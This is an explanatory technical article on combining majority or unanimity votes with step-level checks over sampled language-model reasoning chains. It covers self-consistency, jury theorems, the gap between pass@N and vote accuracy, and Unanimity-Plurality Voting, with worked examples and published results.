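# Combining step checks with majority or unanimity votes over sampled reasoning chains

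## Reasoning chains, step checks and the places where a vote can be taken

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. When a question needs several steps of working, people usually have the model write out the working before it answers. If the model is run twice on the same question, the working will often differ, and sometimes the answer will too. A user can sample many solutions and take a vote, returning the answer that most of them reach. A user can also run a checker over each step of each solution and drop the solutions with mistakes. Researchers have combined votes and checks in several ways that look similar but establish quite different things about an answer, mostly because "majority" and "unanimity" can apply to several different objects.

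### How a model writes a reasoning chain

The model writes a solution one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get probabilities for the next token. It repeats this until the solution is complete.

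A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls the draw. The program divides the network's raw score for each token, $z_v$, by $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay as the model computed them. At $T = 0.5$ the four above become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, so the most likely token gains probability and the least likely ones lose it. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the most likely token and the program picks it every time. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) identifies this limit with greedy decoding. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature only controls how widely the program explores a distribution the model has already fixed, so the network itself is unchanged.

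Voting therefore requires a temperature above zero. With greedy decoding, ten runs are in principle ten copies of one solution, so their agreement provides no more evidence than a single run. If the temperature is too high, the program starts to draw tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the solution. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace this effect in AI agents, where it can lead to a different search query or code edit. In a maths solution, it can lead to a different method, or to a slip that another run avoids. Hydari and Iqbal also note that request batching and numerical routines on a hosted service can shift the probabilities slightly, so even greedy runs, which involve no random sampling, may not match exactly.

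A *reasoning chain* is one sampled solution, written as a sequence of steps that ends in a final answer. Other names for it in the literature are "chain of thought" and "trace". $N$ is the number of chains sampled for one question, and $m$ is the number of steps in a chain.

A program can extract the final answer from each chain and compare them, often by looking for a phrase such as "the answer is". This works well when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. A proof has no short answer to count, so voting on answers doesn't help, but checking the steps still does.

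Steps are harder to define. Many systems cut the text at blank lines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of maths solutions with expert labels for errors, found that this broke some solutions into fragments too short to mean anything and left others with several inferences in one paragraph, so they had a language model redraw the breaks. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, instead trained their model to write one step per line. In some tasks, the steps are already clear. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a step is the move of one disk. How the text is divided matters because a rule such as "every step must pass" means something different when a chain is cut into four steps than when the same chain is cut into twenty.

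### A right answer and a valid chain

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) opens with a school maths problem about a six-sided die. The task is to find how much greater, in percentage terms, the chance of rolling above 3 is than the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row. Three of the six faces exceed 3, so the first chance is 50%. The chance of two even rolls is 50% × 50%, or 25%. The difference is 25%.

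The model they tested, GPT-3.5-turbo, also answered 25%. Its chain ran as follows:

- Two of the six outcomes are greater than 3, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3.
- Three outcomes out of 36 give two even numbers (2-4, 4-6 and 6-2), so the probability is 3/36, or 1/12.
- The difference is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, or 25%.

Both counts are wrong. The faces 4, 5 and 6 all exceed 3, so that probability is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Nine of the 36 ordered pairs consist of two even numbers, so that probability is 1/4 rather than 1/12. Both wrong values are too low by 1/6, so the errors cancel in the subtraction.

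This chain has the right final answer and is not valid. *Answer correctness* is a match between the final answer and the reference answer. A *valid chain* is one in which every step is correct. Ling and colleagues write the second property as a conjunction,

$$V(S) = V(s_1) \wedge V(s_2) \wedge \dots \wedge V(s_m),$$

where $V(s_i)$ is true if step $s_i$ follows from the question, its context and the earlier steps. One bad step is enough to make $V(S)$ false.

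If every step in a chain is correct, the last step states a correct answer, so a wrong answer means there is a mistake somewhere in the chain, unless the question is ambiguous or the answer key is faulty. A right answer, however, can come from a chain with faulty steps. Besides errors that cancel, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) lists lucky guesses and questions whose answers the model has memorised. *GRACE* (2026), which examines reasoning over a supplied text, describes another way this happens, in which the model makes a faulty step, partly notices the problem later and adjusts its conclusion without correcting the step.

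Whether that last chain counts as valid depends on the checker's rules, so a reported share of valid chains is hard to interpret without knowing them. *OPV* (2025) instructs checkers to treat a step as correct if a later step properly repairs it. Yeadon and colleagues would mark the same step as an error because they look for the first false claim, although they do not penalise a model for trying an approach and dropping it. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if the solution's validity depends on it, while Yeadon and colleagues do not mark an unsupported claim as an error if it is plausible.

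Steps that follow a mistake are harder to judge. In the die example, the subtraction is done correctly but uses two wrong numbers, so the step follows from its premises but is false as a statement about dice. Zheng and colleagues avoid having to judge such steps by asking only for the earliest error, and Lightman and colleagues likewise stop labelling at the first incorrect step. This is enough to determine whether the whole chain is valid.

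Validity is also a property of the text alone. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from faithfulness, meaning that the written steps reflect what the model relied on to reach its answer. A model could reach an answer by a shortcut and then write a valid derivation of it. A step checker would correctly pass that derivation, because a valid derivation is a good reason to accept the answer however the model reached it.

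### Step checkers and their errors

A *step check* is a judgement of whether one step is correct given what it relies on. Three kinds of checker are common.

- **A prompted model.** A general language model receives the problem and the chain, with an instruction to look for mistakes. The prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for instance, lists guessing, skipped steps, logical and arithmetic errors, and misused theorems.
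- **A process reward model (PRM).** This is a model trained to score the individual steps of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on human labels, and it outputs a probability that each step is correct.
- **A formal tool.** A language model translates the step into a formal language such as Lean, and software then tests whether the formal statement has a proof. *Safe* (2025) does this step by step: for a rearranged inequality, the old form becomes the premise and the new form the thing to prove.

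Lean, the formal tool, gives the firmest verdict, but *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean verifies only the statement it receives. If the translation drops an assumption or reverses an implication, Lean may certify a true statement that is no longer the step in question. Some steps also cannot be translated at all.

Any checker's output usually becomes a *verdict*, a single decision to accept or reject a step or a whole chain. A PRM's score becomes a verdict once someone sets a cut-off. A *false acceptance* passes a flawed chain or a wrong answer, and a *false rejection* rejects a sound chain or a right answer.

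Papers more often use "false positive" and "false negative", but the definition of a positive varies between them. Lightman and colleagues use "false positives" for solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, as does *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Ling and colleagues use the term for the opposite error, valid chains that their checker wrongly flags. For Yeadon and colleagues, a positive case is a chain that contains an error, while Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call a proof positive when it is correct.

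Even plainer terms such as "false acceptance" depend on what the checker is meant to judge. A checker that passes the die chain has made a false acceptance if it was meant to judge the reasoning, but no error if it was meant to judge the answer.

### What is voting on what

A *majority* is more than half of the votes. A *plurality* is more votes than any other option gets. If ten chains split four, three and three, the leading answer has a plurality but not a majority. *Unanimity* means that all votes agree. An *answer vote* returns the final answer that most chains reach. In the literature this is called self-consistency or majority voting, though the rule is usually a plurality. When one item is checked repeatedly, $r$ is the number of checks and $t$ is the number of approvals required. Unanimity sets $t = r$, and a majority rule sets $t$ to the smallest whole number above $r/2$.

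These rules can apply at four places. The examples use the die question.

| What is counted | Majority or plurality | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers of several chains | Six of ten chains end in 25%, so the system returns 25% | The system returns 25% only if all ten chains end in it |
| Steps of one chain | Seldom useful: an argument with two good steps out of three is still a bad argument | A three-step chain passes only if all three steps pass |
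| Verdicts on one step or one chain | Two of three checks approve, so the item passes | One rejection among three checks is enough to reject the item |
| Candidates for the next step | Three of five drafts of the first line give 3/6, so that line goes into the chain | The chain continues only if all five drafts agree |

So "the chains were unanimous" and "the chain passed unanimously" have almost nothing in common. Comparing answers doesn't check the reasoning. Ten chains could all miscount the die in the same way and all print 25%, which is the right answer, even though none of the chains is valid. They could also agree on a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) compares unanimous answers to a panel of physicians who all give the same diagnosis. They may all know the answer or all share one misconception, and the tally is the same in both cases.

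Unanimity over steps and unanimity over verdicts both apply to a single chain, but they guard against different failures. A chain is valid only if every step is valid, so every step must pass. Requiring every verdict to approve is a policy for dealing with a checker that misses errors. Huang and colleagues adopt it because they consider overlooked errors the main weakness of model-based checking, so they let one credible objection outweigh several approvals. If the checker raised many groundless objections, there would be reason to prefer a majority. Under both kinds of unanimity, each additional step or check creates another chance of rejecting a valid chain.

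Votes on candidate steps take place earlier than the other votes, which begin once at least one chain exists. Meyerson and colleagues vote while the chain is being written, so that a bad step loses before any later step depends on it. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) takes a related approach after the chains are written, keeping the steps that many chains share and filtering out those that few contain.

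Real systems combine these rules. Unanimity-Plurality Voting, introduced by Ling and colleagues, takes a majority vote over the verdicts on each step, keeps only the chains in which every step passes, and then takes a plurality vote among the answers of those chains. Calling such a system "majority voting" or "unanimity" describes very little of it without saying at which stage the rule applies.

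### More right answers, or better grounds for trusting them

People combine votes and checks to get more final answers right and to have better grounds for trusting the answers the system gives. The second aim may mean giving fewer answers. The *answer rate* is the share of questions that a system answers, correctly or not. Ling and colleagues say they want rigorous reasoning more than a higher score, and they would have the system output "unknown" when no chain passes the check.

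The aims can conflict even with a perfect checker. Suppose a model produces five chains for the die question. Three contain the miscounts and end in 25%, and the other two end in different, wrong answers. An answer vote returns 25%, which is right. A flawless step checker rejects all five chains, so the system returns no answer. That loses a correct answer under the first aim, but it is the proper outcome under the second, because none of the chains gave a good reason to believe 25%.

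If the checker makes one mistake and passes a chain that ends in a wrong answer, that chain is the only one left and wins the vote. The system then returns an error that plain voting would have avoided, and also gives the user false assurance that the reasoning is sound.

In some tasks the two aims don't conflict. The output of a Towers of Hanoi run is the list of moves itself, so it can't be correct if a move is wrong. In most question answering, a chain can reach the right answer through a wrong step, and experiments there tend to measure only the final answer because it is easier to check. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on judgements of individual steps, but graded the solutions it selected by their final answers. The die chain would get full marks under that grading. Yeadon and colleagues label the answer and the first false step separately, which requires someone who knows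 the relevant physics to read the whole derivation closely.

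## Voting on the final answer

An answer vote discards everything in a chain except its last line. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method under the name self-consistency. It runs as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt that contains a few worked examples and then the question. For arithmetic, they reused eight handwritten examples from earlier work.
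2. Sample $N$ chains independently. With PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, they sampled 40 chains at $T = 0.7$ and drew each token from the 40 most likely ones.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain. In arithmetic, this is the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. Count how often each answer occurs and return the most frequent one.

If $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, the method returns

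$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if chain $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. The formula leaves ties open, so a program also needs a rule for those, such as a random pick among the leaders.

Counting the answers from sampled chains can beat greedy decoding because many different chains can end in the same answer. The probability of sampling an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in it. Suppose greedy decoding follows a chain that has a probability of 2% and ends in 18, while thousands of less likely chains, with a combined probability of 60%, end in 26. A vote over sampled chains will nearly always return 26, even though greedy decoding returns 18 every time.

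On GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains. A weaker model, UL2-20B, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model assigned to the chain, and PaLM-540B got 74.1%. These probabilities were nearly the same for every chain, so the weighted vote was close to a plain count.

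They hypothesized that the gain arises because correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is true of only some questions, and the average over a benchmark doesn't show which ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, there are two options, one of which is right, and the theorem has two premises. Every voter picks the right option with the same probability $p$, which is greater than 1/2. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is. The probability that a majority is right then rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and tends to 1:

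$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

If three voters are each right independently with probability $p = 0.6$, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, computed larger cases: 0.753 for 11 voters, 0.926 for 51 and 0.979 for 101. At $p = 0.51$, the majority of 1,001 voters is right with probability only 0.737. When $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. At $p = 0.4$, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single voter.

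For a fixed question, chains from one model satisfy the independence premise because the program draws each chain from the same distribution without reference to the others. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) checked for remaining dependence across five separate sampling sessions on the same questions and found almost none, with a correlation of about 0.0007.

The premise about competence is the one that fails, because a model may be right 90% of the time on one question and 40% of the time on another. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of question, each with two possible answers. A single chain is right 65% of the time on average, which seems to meet Condorcet's condition and would imply near-perfect accuracy for a large vote. But a large vote gets only the first kind right, so it scores 50%, 15 points worse than a single chain.

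The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension in jury theorems. If we hold fixed everything that affects all the voters, such as misleading evidence, their votes become independent, but in some cases the voters are then more likely to be wrong than right. If we instead average over cases, the voters may be competent overall, but they tend to fail together on the hard ones.

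### Winning with a minority of right chains

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which lowers the accuracy each voter needs. List and Goodin proved a version of the theorem for plurality votes in which $p$ can be well below one half, as long as the right answer is more probable than any single wrong answer. Under that condition, the probability that the right answer wins tends to 1 as the number of independent voters grows.

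The next table compares two invented questions. On both, a single chain is right 35% of the time. On question A, the wrong chains split among four different answers, with probabilities 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%. Question B contains a phrase that many chains misread in the same way, so the remaining 65% all end in one wrong answer. The figures for A's vote come from List and Goodin's calculations, which count a tie as a failure, and those for B follow from Condorcet's formula. The last column gives the probability that at least one of $N$ chains is right, $1 - 0.65^N$, which is the same for both questions.

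| Chains | Vote right on A | Vote right on B | At least one chain right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 11 | 50.6% | 14.9% | 99.1% |
| 51 | 88.3% | 1.4% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 97.4% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A single chain has a 35% chance of being right on both question A and question B. A vote over 101 chains almost always gets question A right, but has only a 0.1% chance of getting question B right, because the wrong answers coincide more often on question B.

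### Where the vote ends up

The *modal answer* to a question is the one that the model gives most often if sampled without limit. Bay and Yearick proved that the vote converges to it. As $N$ grows, the share of chains ending in each answer approaches that answer's probability, by the law of large numbers, so the most probable answer eventually leads the count and stays there. For a single question with a unique modal answer, vote accuracy therefore tends to 1 if that answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over a benchmark,

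$$\text{vote accuracy} \;\to\; \text{share of questions whose modal answer is right}.$$

On a benchmark with equal numbers of questions like A and B, accuracy would rise from 35% with one chain to about 49% with 101, but no number of chains would raise it above 50%.

*pass@N*, the share of questions on which at least one of $N$ chains is right, has no such ceiling. It keeps rising with $N$ as long as the model has some chance of correctly answering the questions it has so far missed. On question B, pass@N goes to 1 while vote accuracy goes to 0 for the same chains.

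How quickly the vote settles depends on how close the race is. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, bounded the probability of the wrong outcome. If the right answer has probability $p_1$ and is the modal one, the vote misses it with probability at most

$$\sum_{k \ge 2} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k})^2},$$

where the $p_k$ are the probabilities of the wrong answers. On question A, the closest rival has 20% against 35%, and its term shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) for every 48 additional chains. If the probabilities were 34%, 33% and 33%, the same reduction would take about 13,400 chains. List and Goodin's figures for that case agree: with 1,001 voters, the right answer wins only 48.9% of the time.

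Bay and Yearick's advice on when to stop sampling works poorly for these close races. They suggest sampling until $N$ is on the order of the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, which measures how widely the answers are spread but not the margin between the top two. For the 34–33–33 question this number is about 3, yet a vote over three chains, or even three hundred, doesn't reliably identify the most likely answer. The advice works for a typical question, where one answer has a clear lead.

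### The measured gap

To compare pass@N with vote accuracy, researchers usually sample one large batch of chains and work out what smaller batches would have given. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), which tests models on matching names in a text to the right person or thing, sets out the standard formulas. If $c$ of $M$ sampled chains are right, the probability that a random $N$ of them include a right one is

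$$1 - \binom{M-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

If three of ten chains are right, a random subset of five includes at least one right chain with probability $1 - 21/252$, or 92%. Vote accuracy is the average result over subsets of the same size, and a two-way tie that includes the right answer counts as half a success.

Bay and Yearick applied such measures to published sampling logs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a single chain was right 77% of the time on average. The vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%, while pass@10,000 reached 100%. On about one question in eight, then, the model had produced the right answer at least once but the vote selected a different one. The gap was smaller for the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 93% with a single chain, 97% with the vote and 100% on pass@10,000.

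The gap was much wider for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A single chain was right about 27% of the time. With 256 chains, at least one was right on 88% of the questions, but the vote returned the right answer on only 45%, barely more than with 64 chains. More than half of the chains were right on just 20% of the questions. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from questions like A, where most chains were wrong but disagreed with one another.

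A pass@N figure is partly luck when $N$ is large or there are few possible answers. Someone guessing at random among four options will be right at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Even on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, some of the right answers among 10,000 chains may come from faulty reasoning. The gap is therefore a loose upper limit on what better selection could recover.

Questions like B are common on hard material. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports an experiment that sampled 64 chains per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single chain, the vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

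These results are compatible because the losses and gains differ in size. On a question where one chain in ten is right, voting can lower accuracy by at most ten points. On a question where the right answer leads with 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to sixty points. Bahuguna found a few gains as large as 66 and 70 points, though the worst losses were 46 and 47. The count of harmed questions treats small and large losses equally, so it isn't a reason to stop voting if the aim is a higher average score. The count matters more to a user who needs to trust the answer to one particular question, since the vote may have made a wrong answer look well supported.

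### Reasoning models

The Llama models in these measurements date from 2024, and most are small. Neither they nor Qwen2.5-7B were trained, as reasoning models are, to write long chains before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of long reasoning using Qwen3, a family of open models whose reasoning mode the user can switch on or off without changing the network. Althoubi sampled eight chains per question on five benchmarks.

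Wrong answers to the same question matched each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. The difference remained when Althoubi compared only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same question matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. By the logic of questions A and B, more agreement among wrong answers should make voting less useful.

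But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the chains were right, which are the ones a vote can get wrong. With reasoning on, that share fell from 11.4% to 3.4% on MATH-500 and from 80% to 17% on problems from AIME, an American school competition. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Voting over eight chains raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off, removing a little under a third of the errors each time. Across all eight models in the study, including the Olmo-3-Think and Gemma-3 families, voting removed an average of about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

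Althoubi also reports token counts. On MATH-500, one Qwen3-8B chain with reasoning on was more accurate than a vote of eight chains with reasoning off, and it used little more than half as many tokens. The single chain took about 5,250 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time, while the eight chains took about 9,600 tokens and their vote was right 89.4% of the time.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 questions from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests. A vote over 16 chains got 69.6% right with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, 81.3% with gpt-oss-20b and 84.2% with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The average was 78.4%, about 9 points below the 87.7% of cases in which at least one of the 16 chains had the right answer. The same gap was 43 points for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500. Better models can't explain all of this difference, because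 some of it comes from using different questions and numbers of chains.

Doubling the number of chains from eight to 16 made little difference for these models. With eight chains, the vote scored 71.3% for gpt-oss-20b, 78.0% for Qwen3-30B and 84.0% for the DeepSeek model. With 16, it scored about three points higher for gpt-oss-20b, about the same for Qwen3-30B and slightly lower for the DeepSeek model. Ma and Zhang also sampled eight more chains from the same model and replaced the original answer if at least five of the new chains agreed on a different one. This raised accuracy by 0.7 points. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the new chains agreed on a different answer less than 5% of the time. At least five repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time, and in most of the remaining cases no answer got five votes.

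None of these studies covers the strongest commercial models, so the size of the gap for those models is unknown. The convergence result still applies to them because it does not depend on how good the model is.

Voting seems to help least when the model has to act as well as reason. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested models on tasks that take several actions and found that a vote over three runs added 0 to 2 percentage points. An early wrong action committed the run to a bad path, and repeated runs often ended in the same wrong answer.

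### What a step check could add

Voting ignores how each chain reached its answer, and it is hard to improve on among methods that do the same. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that if all voters are equally accurate, and independent given the right answer, no other rule for combining their answers has a higher expected accuracy. They name repeated sampling from one model as a case where this applies. Even the best rule fails on question B, because the vote split would be the same if the 65% were right and the other 35% shared one mistake.

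To do better, a system needs information beyond the vote count, and the reasoning steps that the vote discards are an obvious source. On question B, only the wrong chains contain a misread phrase. A checker that catches the misreading can remove enough wrong chains to change the winning answer. If it rejects right and wrong chains at the same rate, the proportions stay the same, and the extra computation only makes the vote smaller.

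The checker is also limited to the answers that the model has sampled. In Ma and Zhang's data, the 16 sampled chains included the right answer in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, so perfect selection among them would have raised accuracy from 78.4% to 87.7%. Even a flawless step checker may fall short of that, since it rejects right answers that only faulty chains reach, as in the die example. Other methods can produce new answers, which a step checker can't. When Ma and Zhang had the models write programs to compute the answer, and replaced the vote if at least six of eight programs agreed on something else, accuracy rose by 2.6 points and no right answer became wrong.

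## Discarding chains that fail a step check before voting

The simplest way to combine a step check with a vote is to discard every chain that fails the check and count the answers of the rest. Ling and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023, in a method they called Unanimity-Plurality Voting. The filter made the vote slightly less accurate, but the remaining chains were considerably sounder. They published enough detail about the discarded chains to work out why.

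### How Unanimity-Plurality Voting works

In ordinary prose, a step seldom shows which earlier facts it relies on. Ling and colleagues therefore had the model write its chains in a fixed format, Natural Program, in which every fact and every step has a number and each step cites the lines it uses. Their prompt for word problems contains one worked example, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Alice gets 5 apples.
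2. An apple costs 2 dollars, and Alice gets 50% off.
3. Alice sells 2 of the apples for 1 dollar.
4. The question: how much money is Alice out?
5. (by 2) An apple costs 1 dollar after the discount.
6. (by 1 and 5) Five apples cost 5 dollars.
7. (by 3) Alice gets 1 dollar back.
8. (by 6 and 7) Alice is out 5 − 1 = 4 dollars.
9. (by 4 and 8) The answer is 4 dollars.

Lines 1 to 4 restate the question, and lines 5 to 9 are the chain. To check line 6, a program builds a prompt from lines 1, 5 and 6 only. The checker, again GPT-3.5-turbo, examines whether every number in the step comes from the cited lines, whether the logic holds, and whether the arithmetic is right. It then ends its reply with "yes", or with "no" if any of these checks fails. The program counts any other ending, such as "not applicable", as a yes.

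The whole method has four stages:

1. Sample $N = 10$ chains in this format at $T = 0.7$.
2. Collect $r = 3$ verdicts on each step and let the majority decide whether the step passes.
3. Discard every chain in which at least one step fails.
4. Return the most frequent answer among the surviving chains.

The computation needed grows with the number of chains, the steps per chain and the verdicts per step. Ten chains of five steps, with three verdicts per step, need 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 checks, on top of the ten calls that generated the chains. Each check also includes its own working, which is usually longer than the step it examines.

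### What the checker caught

Ling and colleagues tested the checker on 50 valid and 50 flawed human-labeled items from each of six datasets. When GPT-3.5-turbo checked whole chains, it passed 97% of the valid items but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, averaging 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When it checked one step at a time against the cited lines, it passed 85% of the valid items and caught 54% of the flawed ones, averaging 69%.

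Splitting the chain into steps wasn't enough to produce this gain. The average was 57% when the prompt for each step contained the full question and all earlier steps, and 53% when it contained only the cited lines, without a worked example of a check.

The paper describes the flawed items as 50 chains with mistakes in its account of the experiment, but as 50 flawed steps in the captions of several result tables. The difference matters because the checker has several chances to flag a flawed chain, including by flagging a correct step, but only one chance to flag a single flawed step.

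The next table shows how well the checker performed and how accurate the vote was before and after filtering. Both votes used ten chains in the Natural Program format.

| Dataset | Valid items passed | Flawed items caught | Vote, no filter | Vote after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84% | 84% | 87.05% | 86.01% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 72% | 62% | 70.34% | 69.49% |
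| MATH (competition problems) | 70% | 76% | 36.75% | 36.48% |
| AddSub (simple arithmetic) | 95% | 40% | 93.67% | 93.54% |
| Date (calendar questions) | 90% | 56% | 72.49% | 71.45% |
| Last Letters (joining the last letters of words) | 96% | 6% | 92.98% | 92.60% |

Filtering lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. GSM8K, where the checker did best, had one of the two largest falls. GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old, so these figures don't predict how much a current checker would catch, but the reasons for the fall apply more generally.

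### Why the vote got worse

Ling and colleagues say one major cause of the fall is that the check removes chains that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. In their example, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April, and the model must find April's total. Its first step correctly computes 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cites only the line about April. The checker rejects the step because its prompt is missing the figure 0.81, which comes from the line about March.

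This example is weaker than the die chain. The rainfall step follows from the question, so it is valid under Ling and colleagues' definition, and only its citation is wrong. A user has reason to reject the chain if they want an exact record of which fact supports which step, but not if they only want sound reasoning.

The checker also rejected correct steps with correct citations. In one case, the cited lines stated that ten dozen doughnuts make 120. The checker rejected the next step, which multiplied 120 by a price of 2 dollars, on the ground that 120 did not come from the given information.

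Data in the paper's appendix help in weighing these causes. On 91.6% of GSM8K questions, the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes were more than two votes apart, so the filter was unlikely to change the result. For the other 8.4%, the appendix's percentages convert to the following counts per 1,000 chains.

| Chains on close GSM8K questions | Before | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
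| Right answer, sound reasoning | 261 | 54 | 207 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 233 | 174 | 59 |
| Wrong answer | 506 | 205 | 301 |

The filter removed 228 chains with the right answer and 205 with a wrong one, so the right answer's share of the votes fell from 49.4% to 46.9%. Ling and colleagues' explanation accounts for 174 of the 228 lost votes. Removing only those 174 chains and the 205 with wrong answers would have raised the share to 51.6%, so the fall depended on the other 54, which were false rejections. These totals combine many questions, each with its own vote, so they indicate only the direction of the effect.

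In the same counts, filtering raised the share of chains with both a right answer and sound reasoning from 26% to 37%. Among chains with the right answer, the share with sound reasoning rose from 53% to 78%. A user who reads the reasoning behind a correct answer is therefore better off with the filter, even though the vote is right slightly less often.

The filter was also worse at removing the flawed chains that could mislead a vote. It removed 75% of the flawed chains that ended in the right answer but only 41% of those that ended in a wrong one. One likely reason is that a citation slip leaves an unexplained number in the step without making the answer wrong, whereas a misreading of the question can produce a wrong answer through steps that look consistent. In an example of such a misreading from Ling and colleagues, a girl has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the question asks how many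 pennies she has after receiving more. The model converted the quarters into pennies and continued from there, and the checker didn't catch the mistake.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) gives a more recent example, in which a model checked its own solution to a word problem. The girl in the problem gets paid for mowing lawns only after her first four mowings, but the solution counted pay for all of them. The model quoted the relevant clause word for word, then marked the solution as matching it.

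### Later tests of the same filter

In *Zero-Shot Verification-guided Chain of Thoughts*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2025) tested the filter on two small open models, SOLAR 10.7B and Phi-3 Mini, with 20 chains per question. Their prompts contained no worked examples, and the checker received the question and all the steps so far instead of a set of cited lines. On GSM8K, filtering raised SOLAR's accuracy from 84.91% to 84.99% and lowered Phi-3's from 90.75% to 90.37%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, it changed each model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

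The GSM8K result is surprising because SOLAR looked like a good checker there, judged by final answers alone. On a balanced sample, it passed 93% of the chains that ended in the right answer and rejected 75% of the others. A likely explanation is that the sample pools chains from thousands of questions. Rejecting a wrong chain doesn't help on a question where the right answer already leads, and SOLAR's average over all questions can be high even if it does poorly on the few where the vote is close or wrong.

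GSM8K has since become too easy to settle the question. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* reports results for three larger open models, including Llama-3.3-70B. A vote over four chains was right in 96.9% of 1,170 cases, and at least one of the four chains was right in 99.0%. The chains disagreed in only 88 cases, and a perfect selector could have corrected the vote in just 24 of those. Because a checker could improve the results so little, the experimenters did not run one on these models.

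The system in *Route-Verify-Vote* (Xiao, 2026) came second in a 2026 competition on commonsense reasoning, in which a model has to pick out every correct option from four. Its "verify" stage is an instruction in the prompt that generates the chain, telling the model to judge each option separately and recheck the constraints before it answers. Despite its name, the system does not discard chains that fail this check. Xiao did not test a version without the instruction, so the results can't separate the effect of checking from that of voting.

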